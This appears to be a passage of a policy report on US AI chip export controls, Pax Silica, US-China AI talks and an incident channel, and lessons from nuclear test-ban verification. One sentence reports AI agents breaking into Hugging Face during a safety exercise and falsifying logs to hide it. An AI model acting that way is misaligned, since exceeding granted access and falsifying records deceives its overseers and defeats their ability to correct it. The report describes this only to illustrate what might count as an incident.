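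BIS judges other companies case by case, considering American security interests and each company's record of complying with export rules. *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this approval process "undefined". The most valuable part of the agreement for a private Emirati company therefore still depends on conditions that BIS has not spelled out.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts (Mondaq, *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, 2026). To stay on the list after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval like anyone else, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

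The time limit resembles the instalments in the hypothetical bargain over inspections and chips. If G42 let chips leak to China, BIS could end the exemption before the company received everything it wanted. This threat would weaken as deliveries continued, because BIS cannot easily recover chips already running in Abu Dhabi.

Approving buyers by name works best against false end users, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has examined each buyer. It gives less control over what approved buyers later do with the chips. The Emirati side also faces a risk, because its investments in American data centres would be hard to withdraw if BIS later shortened the list of approved buyers.

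### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The initiative covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes the declaration the seven countries signed as a framework for strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security.

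By August 2026 the Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories. Ten countries joined in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The EU signed at about the same time, committing to work with global partners "to advance AI and supply chain security", according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Council of Europe's AI convention gained signatures more slowly.

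Pax Silica probably grew faster because it required less of its members. Neither ITIF nor the Commission mentions a duty to inspect data centres, investigate buyers or refuse a suspicious export. As they describe it, the declaration is mainly meant to keep supplies flowing to its members. Members worried about mineral shortages have good reason to sign, and they can do so without first agreeing on how to stop chips from leaving the group.

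ITIF reports that the participants are still developing new agreements, investment projects and ways to cooperate on supply chains. For now, the diversion rules that bind companies come from national export law and, for American chips, mostly from the Commerce Department.

A separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories by August. It covers expanding access to AI, encouraging countries to develop and use it, and building digital infrastructure. It appears to be the declaration whose wording the State Department published in June. MLex reports that countries commit in that declaration to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government can therefore support wider access to AI without joining the supply-chain group, but the chips needed for that access remain subject to export controls.

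### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months after announcing that it would not enforce the old one. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

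Unusually, the announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue it. The United States' trouble settling its own rules may help explain why its agreements with partner countries came first.

The main new control, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban.

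"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold is about 750 H100s. TechCrunch reached the same figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

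Suppose a large data centre in Thailand rents 500 H100s to a Chinese car maker. That comes to 8 million units, below the threshold. If the car maker rents 300 more at a second site, and the operator connects the two sites so that they work as one, the total is 12.8 million and the operator needs a licence. It needs one even if it bought all the chips legally years earlier, because the rule also covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips.

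The threshold leaves some room for evasion. The car maker could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, 7,000 in total, without crossing the threshold at any of them. But it would struggle to train one large model on those chips, because connecting the sites would make the chips count together.

Suppliers must also find out who uses the data centres they supply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks, including whether companies in the restricted countries own or control any of its users. *Controls In The Cloud* and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) say that if the data centre will not provide this information, the rule presumes the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*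 (2026) describes the refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

The control extends to intermediaries. If a Singaporean laboratory rents enough computing power to train a model and then provides the model to a Chinese company, the data centre may need a licence even though no Chinese company used its chips. This closes an obvious loophole, but a chip exporter may struggle to learn what a laboratory that rents from its customer plans to do with a model. A false end user can also rent computing power as easily as it can order chips. Document checks will not always expose one, and monitoring built into the chips is still largely at the research stage.

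An exception covers computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products to shoppers or posts to social media users. A Chinese retailer could keep renting chips for this purpose if the data centre files a report. If the retailer also used the chips to train a chatbot, the exception would no longer apply.

Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue serving these customers without one face "future export restrictions".

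BIS also claimed that some of these arrangements had already been illegal, because the 2023 wording covered data centres where a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about past projects "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with the earlier advice that providing computing power was outside the export regulations.

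WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority to control remote use of chips. BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to do so. If a court found that BIS lacks those powers, it could invalidate much of the control on rented computing, though the ordinary licence requirements for shipping chips would probably survive. Partners that rely on American rules to stop diversion therefore depend on the outcome of a dispute to which they are not parties.

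The rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that largely determine what it can do. The new controls therefore mainly cover computing power, and a Chinese company that obtained the weights of a finished American model would not need 750 chips to train it again.

### Singapore as partner and diversion risk

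The official text confirms that the rule covers Singapore. A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. BIS describes the risk of diversion in these countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. The commerce secretary, in consultation with the secretary of state or the national security adviser, can add more countries.

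Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration 11 months earlier. Its signature did not earn it an exemption. Amazon could equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence if someone filed the required reports, but a Singaporean competitor across the road would have to apply for one. (Morrison Foerster says the exporter makes the reports, and Katten says the recipient does.)

Chip designers from Israel, another founder, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, so factories abroad may need a licence to hand over advanced chips they have made for an Israeli company. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers that do not already have approved status. The UAE, by contrast, had gained a better status in July, and BIS cited military cooperation and commitments on diversion as its reasons.

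The Singapore case somewhat supports the idea that states can sign a broad agreement and deal with diversion separately. If the founders of Pax Silica had tried to agree first on which of them were diversion risks, Singapore might have stayed out or Washington might have refused to include it. Instead they signed, others joined, and the United States kept its power to restrict chips.

The disadvantage for Singapore is that it did not negotiate the diversion rules as a party to an agreement. In a negotiated agreement, it could have offered customs inspections or a register of data-centre customers in return for a promise of licence-free chips. Under the American rule, it can submit a comment by 19 January, like anyone else.

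The precedent applies best when one country controls the supply. Washington did not need Singapore's or China's consent to impose the licence requirement, although Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A government that wanted to limit diversion but did not make the chips would have to negotiate for rules that the United States can issue on its own. Washington's position would weaken if buyers could get comparable chips elsewhere.

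The licence rule could still damage cooperation within Pax Silica. In early December it had been in force for only a few weeks, too short a time to tell whether the affected signatories would become less willing to share information or invest. BIS has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status. Import restrictions could affect goods unrelated to AI. If the United States used them against another signatory, it would link its general trade with that country to a chip dispute that the Pax Silica declaration did not try to settle.

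## The United States and China: separate talks on AI risk, trade and chips

The American rule on remote access to AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen to discuss the dangers of AI, among other things. Their governments are holding bilateral talks but are not negotiating a treaty. Any wider agreement on AI development would depend on these two states, which have most of the computing power for AI. During 2026 they created separate bodies for trade, investment and AI risk, none of which has chips as its stated subject.

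### Geneva, May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recounts that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

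In 2024 the American and Chinese delegations brought different agendas to the same meeting. An American who tests models could not promise chips, and a Chinese diplomat could say little about how a model had behaved in a test. Shultz and Gromyko also had different core agreements in mind when they arrived in Geneva in 1985, but they set up a group for each side's main concern. Washington rejected the idea of easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, so the Chinese side had little to gain from the American agenda unless it shared the worry about extreme risks, which Singer implies it did not at the time.

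Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) explains the failure differently. An official from the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American team, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. According to the paper, technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva, and the delegates had no authority over frontier models. This seems to conflict with Singer's description of the American delegation. Both accounts could be partly right if the Americans brought experts who had no power to make decisions.

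Later in 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based group, credits the Geneva dialogue with this result in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of its newsletter AI Safety in China. In June 2026 the Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither president wanted to hand that decision to a machine and neither had to restrict an AI company. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of American administration, and the governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years.

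### The bodies created in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two summits produced the structure below.

| Body | Stated purpose | Meetings by early December 2026 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Trade | Trade in non-sensitive goods, including tariff cuts | First meeting by video, 13 November | No final tariff cuts |
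| Agricultural working group, under the Board of Trade | Product rules, market access and farm trade | Beijing, 23–24 November | A promise to keep communicating |
| Board of Investment | Government talks on investment | None reported | None reported |
| AI dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI | One, during the September trade talks | Plans for an incident channel and another round |
| Incident channel | Communication about serious AI incidents | Not applicable | Agreed in principle, with no published rules |

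The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit announced "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. AskFuzz, a news summary website, reports that the fact sheet made the Board of Trade responsible for non-sensitive goods and described the Board of Investment as a platform for the two governments. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a republished Reuters report, says the governments have proposed to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of non-strategic imports from each other. China would reduce tariffs on some farm products, among other goods, and the United States mostly on consumer goods.

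The board is restricted to such goods, so disputes over the most contested products, including advanced chips, are formally handled elsewhere. A dispute over one of the goods it does cover, such as soybeans, can still delay a tariff cut on another, such as toys.

The White House said the board began operating in late September, seven weeks before its first meeting. The farm group held its talks ten days after that meeting. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as calling the exchanges "candid, in-depth, and constructive". The ministry had described the general trade talks in September the same way. Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* adds that the officials announced no tariff changes, no market-opening commitments and no date for another meeting. Farm trade was meant to be the easy subject.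 In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said both sides might want to start with something relatively simple to show results and build trust. Trump also had a domestic motive after his party's losses in the midterm elections.

### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

In May China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US government at first published nothing equivalent, which the Asia Society took as a sign that the US was less ready. Bessent, however, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said his aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the summit, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top"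 on safety, which suggested a wider agenda.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. The first session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States just before the September summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry described it as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had also reported that the two trade teams held it. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026).

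The AI dialogue is therefore a separate subject with its own timetable, but the same two men lead both it and the trade talks. This helps the dialogue because Bessent is close to the president, and because a discussion of AI risk held alongside every trade round is less likely to disappear than the Geneva channel was. But negotiators who handle both tariffs and AI incidents can easily make one depend on the other, even though the two are officially separate. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might also lose its meeting place.

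After the Washington summit, both governments confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which reported no major breakthroughs. The two governments differ about what to call the technology. The White House said they had agreed on "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A caption above Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Caixin, uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributes the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only to the American side.

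The name probably has little effect on what officials discuss, but the difference is a reason to be cautious when one government describes what both agreed.

### The incident channel

Bessent concentrated on the incident channel during the September talks. It is the most specific result of the AI track so far, but its status is still vague. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent treated the direct line for incident warnings as already agreed. Nine days later, The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to "explore" such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear.

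Officials would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In one recent case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent got into a Chinese university's website and damaged nothing, a warning would be required under Triolo's trigger but probably not under the approach Chan expected.

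Each government would also need to hear about the incident before it could warn the other. Triolo pointed out that both would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold and technical staff to run the channel. Without reporting rules, a company that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit may wait until it has finished its own investigation, and the warning could be useless by then.

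A crisis call may also go unanswered. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the planned talks at GovAI, a research organisation, cites the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023. The American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a telephone link set up for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI incident could be just as sensitive, particularly if one side suspected that an apparent accident was an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but in the first hours the affected country may not be able to tell which has happened.

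### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. The United States imposed the restrictions anyway, and the summit still took place. Xi met Trump at the airport, the first time he had done this for a foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and their conversation continued over an unplanned lunch.

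The official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention chips, and neither did Trump in his opening remarks. Xi said that differences they could not resolve immediately should be managed constructively to keep them from escalating. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* took this as a veiled reference to the new rule. Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped to draft the rule, sat beside Trump.

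According to the Chinese account, the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and promised more cooperation on AI and drug control. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported goes further, but it is still unconfirmed in writing. Xi's words are compatible with it but do not mention the armed forces. The two sides announced no rules for the incident channel, no shared tests for AI models, no final tariff cuts and nothing on chips.

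Bessent thought the military understanding would survive the race for AI supremacy because the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The summit offers some support for this view, since a serious dispute over chips did not stop Xi from talking about AI risk three days later. But in 2022, China suspended climate talks, along with military and law-enforcement dialogues, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

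But it was not a hard test, because China was hosting 20 other Asia-Pacific economies that week and would have embarrassed itself by turning a guest away. Xi also had no pending AI agreement that he could have refused to sign. He gave up hardly any leverage by discussing AI safety in general terms, whereas Soviet leaders gave up real leverage in February 1987 when they separated medium-range missiles from missile defence.

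He may also have stayed friendly because of the chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Chinese officials attributed the latest controls to divisions inside the American government and saw Trump as their "best option" for stopping further controls. On this reading, China linked chips to the rest of the relationship, staying friendly on other issues partly in the hope of getting concessions on chips later.

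The dispute continued after the leaders went home. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry listed the remote-access rule among American measures that it said departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to United Daily News' *美政府示警大陸投資風險* (2026). The ministry also complained that the US Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, also runs the Treasury.

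### The missing second session and the Miami summit

The White House said in September that the AI dialogue would meet again by November. VOA reported that the round would probably take place around the Shenzhen summit. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as due that month. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and reported that officials were negotiating, online and in person, over the agenda and participants. As of 4 December, no public reports indicated that the session had happened.

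The governments may have met quietly or postponed the meeting for ordinary reasons. No evidence links the delay, if there was one, to the chip rule. But so far they have held only one formal session of the dialogue, during a round of talks mostly about trade.

Experts who spoke to VOA had proposed modest goals for the second round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Others said that exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices would be enough to show that both governments were serious. Abiri suggested in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would be harder because it could lead to duties for companies. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve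 American leadership.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expects the tariff cuts and the fate of the tariff truce, which runs out on 10 January 2027, to come up for decision there. Reuters does not mention a planned AI agreement. China had another means of retaliation, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. These minerals are used in electronics, so a chip dispute could return to the trade talks even if chips are not on the agenda. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named both the chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal as threats to the détente.

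### Chips for safety

Some people have proposed a "chips for safety" deal that would link AI safety and chip controls, which the governments have kept apart. The United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips, and China would promise stronger AI safety measures. The United States would be A and China would be B in the invented bargain over inspections and chips.

Singer thinks the United States should reject such a deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. He bases his alternative on a change in China since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and a co-founder of the American company Anthropic said their results were similar to his company's. If Chinese officials now worry about these risks for their own reasons, the United States would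 be making concessions to get something China already wants.

In the invented example, B originally lost 2 by accepting inspections and needed the chips to make up for it. If B came to fear AI accidents and gained 1 from inspections instead, both sides could accept inspections alone, and A would get its full 6 without giving up 3 of it for the chips. B might still hold out for the chips, which are worth 5 to it, but by refusing it would forgo the 1 it gains from inspections.

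The strength of this argument depends on what China is asked to do. Singer proposes a narrow exchange about testing, for example on how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would withhold some information, such as the techniques for getting a model to disclose sensitive data and the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into some models. A Chinese laboratory would lose very little in such an exchange. If foreign inspectors examined its data centres or a treaty limited the size of its models, however, it would lose a great deal, so China would have good reason to ask for something in return and the case for a trade would be stronger.

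A trade would also face doubts about enforcement. In 2015 Xi agreed with the United States that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking to help its own companies. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on a government's intent and neither side trusted the other to judge it. A Chinese promise to develop AI safely could be just as hard to check, and the chips would keep working after the promise lapsed.

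It is also unclear how much China would concede on safety in exchange for the chips on offer. The most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for it while China tried to build its own chips. He had a motive to play down the effect of American controls, but if he was right, more H200 licences would be a poor inducement. According to Head Topics, Trump suggested he might allow sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best. He did not ask for safety commitments in return. Washington has less to bargain with because it decides which chips to sell or block without linking those decisions to safety.

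### Why each side thinks chips and safety belong together

Chinese critics say the American position contradicts itself. A China Daily editorial published a week before the Shenzhen summit, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), complained that Washington advocated cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. Kimmel mentions an opinion piece in the Chinese state media that accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

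Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that when each country seeks security through a technological lead, both may end up less secure unless they adopt common guardrails. She wants the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone, and that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict cloud services, open-source models or scientific exchange. She wrote this in May, six months before the United States restricted cloud services on national security grounds.

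Cai describes what this report calls a substantive link. A Chinese official who believes the United States wants to hold China back will hesitate to tell American officials where Chinese models fail. The chip controls strengthen that belief even if they never come up in the AI dialogue, so moving chips to another track would not remove the problem.

The complaint that chip controls damage trust does not rule out safety talks while the controls remain, and several Chinese experts want to start such talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects, such as joint exercises and common terminology. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the Lima understanding by adding detailed procedures for nuclear command and bringing in other nuclear powers. In the proposals that AI Safety in China summarises, neither scholar makes talks conditional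 on changes to chip controls, although these are scholars' opinions and not official policy.

American officials and experts also link the two subjects, but in the opposite direction. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that several people in Washington told her the United States needed stricter export controls before it could slow its own AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over autocracies allows, so they should keep that lead as large as possible.

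This leaves little room for a deal, because China wants looser controls as evidence of good faith, while these Americans want tighter ones before they accept any restraint. Qian objects that nobody could tell her how large a lead would be enough. Chinese models have consistently scored below American ones over the past year, yet Americans still fear that China is catching up. If the required lead grows whenever the actual lead does, tighter controls will never bring the promised slowdown, and China can do nothing to satisfy the American precondition for restraint.

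### The fear that talks buy time

Kimmel describes a vocal group of American policymakers who believe that China will concede very little in direct talks and will use long negotiations to delay changes it dislikes. They point to slow enforcement of earlier Chinese promises on trade and cyber security, and to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They also worry that the two countries may use the same words with different aims, since "secure and controllable" AI could mean AI that is safe for its users or AI that is free of foreign technology.

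The events of November give these critics some support. Head Topics cites American media reports that Trump had put off tougher limits on chips. Asked about his officials' disagreements over how hard to press Beijing, he said he did not want "to insult China just before you get there". Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits while Xi had improved his position.

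But the remote-access rule appeared before the summit, even though its subject mattered a great deal to China. Where Trump did hold back, he was protecting his meeting with Xi and his trade truce. The AI dialogue had met only once and is very unlikely to have been the reason. The critics' fear therefore seems more justified for summit diplomacy in general than for talks between specialists on AI risk.

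Kimmel, who takes several of their complaints seriously, replies that export controls already have a place in economic channels and should stay there. The safety talks could then focus on dangers both countries want to reduce. To identify these dangers, he asked 13 people to rate 12 possible subjects from 1 to 5 for their value and for the chance of progress in official talks. Seven of the raters were former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six had worked on AI safety or Track II talks.

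Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than 50 per cent chance of productive talks. These were nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and repair weaknesses in open-source software. When Kimmel combined value and feasibility, the leading subjects also included AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and misuse by non-state actors. The sample is tiny, and he drew it largely from his professional contacts, but the gap between the groups is still interesting because the more pessimistic group had negotiated with Chinese officials.

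### Expertise in one office, authority in another

The Asia Society doubts that either government has officials who could conduct talks on one of these subjects, even if the two presidents agreed to begin them. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to make decisions, while those with that power lack the specialised knowledge.

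The main American centre of expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Five large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily let it evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its position is also insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations.

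Expertise on AI risks is divided among other agencies. The National Security Agency knows about cyber attacks, and the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons agency have secretly tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his department has little experience of AI and he has only a small staff to coordinate the other agencies. A June 2026 executive order encourages companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, so that security agencies can measure their cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. American officials might therefore be unable to tell their Chinese counterparts at what point they consider a model dangerous, which talks on shared testing standards would need to cover early.

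China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, technology and security ministries, armed forces and expert networks all have some responsibility, but the Asia Society finds no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. American testers would not know whom to call, and a Chinese scientist who agreed with them about a danger might have no way to get a company to act.

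The Asia Society argues that even leaders who want to cooperate will get only "a channel, not a process" without capable agencies behind them, though it says that mistrust and competition remain fundamental. The slow start of the AI dialogue fits this account, but it could also reflect a lack of interest. One way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to see whether either government appoints technical staff to the incident channel, which would require few resources.

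The gap also makes it harder to keep the tracks separate. Without a strong AI agency on either side, the dialogue has gone to trade officials. The US Commerce Department also includes both CAISI and the bureau that writes export controls. A Chinese laboratory that described a weakness in its models to CAISI would have to trust that the information would not reach the bureau's officials, who decide which Chinese companies may use American chips.

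The Asia Society expects the two countries to take at least one or two years to build a mix of expert exchanges, political supervision and small confidence-building measures. It suggests that AI and weapons of mass destruction may be the most manageable early subject, because neither government wants such capabilities to spread. The United States already has testers for that work in its nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories. China's safety framework also names nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as a risk, but Beijing would still have to decide who is responsible for it.

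## Verification of limits on AI development: technical work before a treaty

The United States and China can warn each other about AI incidents without opening their data centres to foreigners. If they agreed to limit the size of the models they train, each would want proof that the other was not secretly exceeding the limit, and most methods of proving this are not ready. Negotiators would have to decide whether specialists could develop these methods on a separate track, and how much the specialists had to finish before governments signed.

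The nuclear test ban is a useful precedent. An international group of scientists spent more than 17 years working out how to detect secret nuclear tests before negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in January 1994. Governments adopted the group's basic design for a detection system, but the treaty has still not entered into force.

### Seismologists without a treaty

Underground tests were the main difficulty. An explosion in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but a deeply buried one may be detectable only by its tremors, like a small earthquake. In 1958 experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to study the problem. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the British delegation proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land. Inspectors would have had to examine events that the posts could not identify. Soviet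 experts expected about 20 of these a year and the Americans about 100, so a technical estimate would have determined how often inspectors crossed a border.

Governments never built the network of monitoring posts designed in 1958. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, the most important part of the subject. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by three scientists at a Norwegian seismic institute, attributes the omission to the lack of a satisfactory scientific basis for verification and adds that the treaty did little to restrict further testing. Console notes that the 1958 network would probably have picked up weaker tremors than its designers expected, so some of the technical doubts that helped keep underground tests out of the treaty were mistaken.

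In July 1976, following a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events. Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, writes in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) that its work was confined to seismology for political reasons. The group met for four weeks a year and included both American and Soviet experts.

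By March 1978 the group had a basic design for a network of more than 50 stations around the world, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process it. Communication lines were slow, so each station would routinely send only a few measurements of every tremor, such as its arrival time and strength. A centre that noticed something suspicious could then ask for the full recording.

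The group tried out its ideas in three large international trials.

| Trial | Participation | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed brief measurements |
| 1991 | Similar to 1984 | Stations also sent full recordings, and Canberra became the fourth centre |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Primary stations sent data continuously to a single centre near Washington |

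The third trial was the most ambitious. Its data centre eventually received information from more than 200 facilities, according to North and Stead, and Console reports that its analysts' bulletins listed 99,212 events. But it began a year after the treaty talks opened. When the talks opened, the scientists had completed two trials and had a plan for the third, which they presented to the negotiators in March 1994.

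These trials showed that institutions in many countries could run the system together and locate tremors. But most of the events were natural earthquakes, so the trials were a weaker test of whether the system would detect an explosion that a government was trying to hide.

### What the diplomats still had to settle

The mandate for the test ban talks, reproduced in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996), required the negotiating committee to take the scientists' work into account and to have at least two working groups, one on verification and one on legal and institutional issues. In 1996 a Russian ambassador chaired the verification group and an Egyptian chaired the other. Both groups sent draft language to the committee's chairman for a single treaty text, so verification had its own track but no separate agreement.

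An expert group led by a British scientist, Peter Marshall, chose the monitoring stations. It based the list of 50 primary seismic stations largely on those in the third trial. The negotiators also saw that the treaty organisation could reuse the trial's data centre design, which would save a great deal of money.

The choice of stations was partly political. Late in 1995 China asked for another hydroacoustic station, which detects sound in the ocean, to be placed north of Norway, and Russia refused. The Norwegian delegation suggested a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen instead, which could record ocean sound waves after they hit the steep shore and passed into the rock. Both sides accepted. Ringdal and Mykkeltveit helped devise this compromise, so they are describing their own success, but it is a good example of specialists finding a solution that diplomats might have missed.

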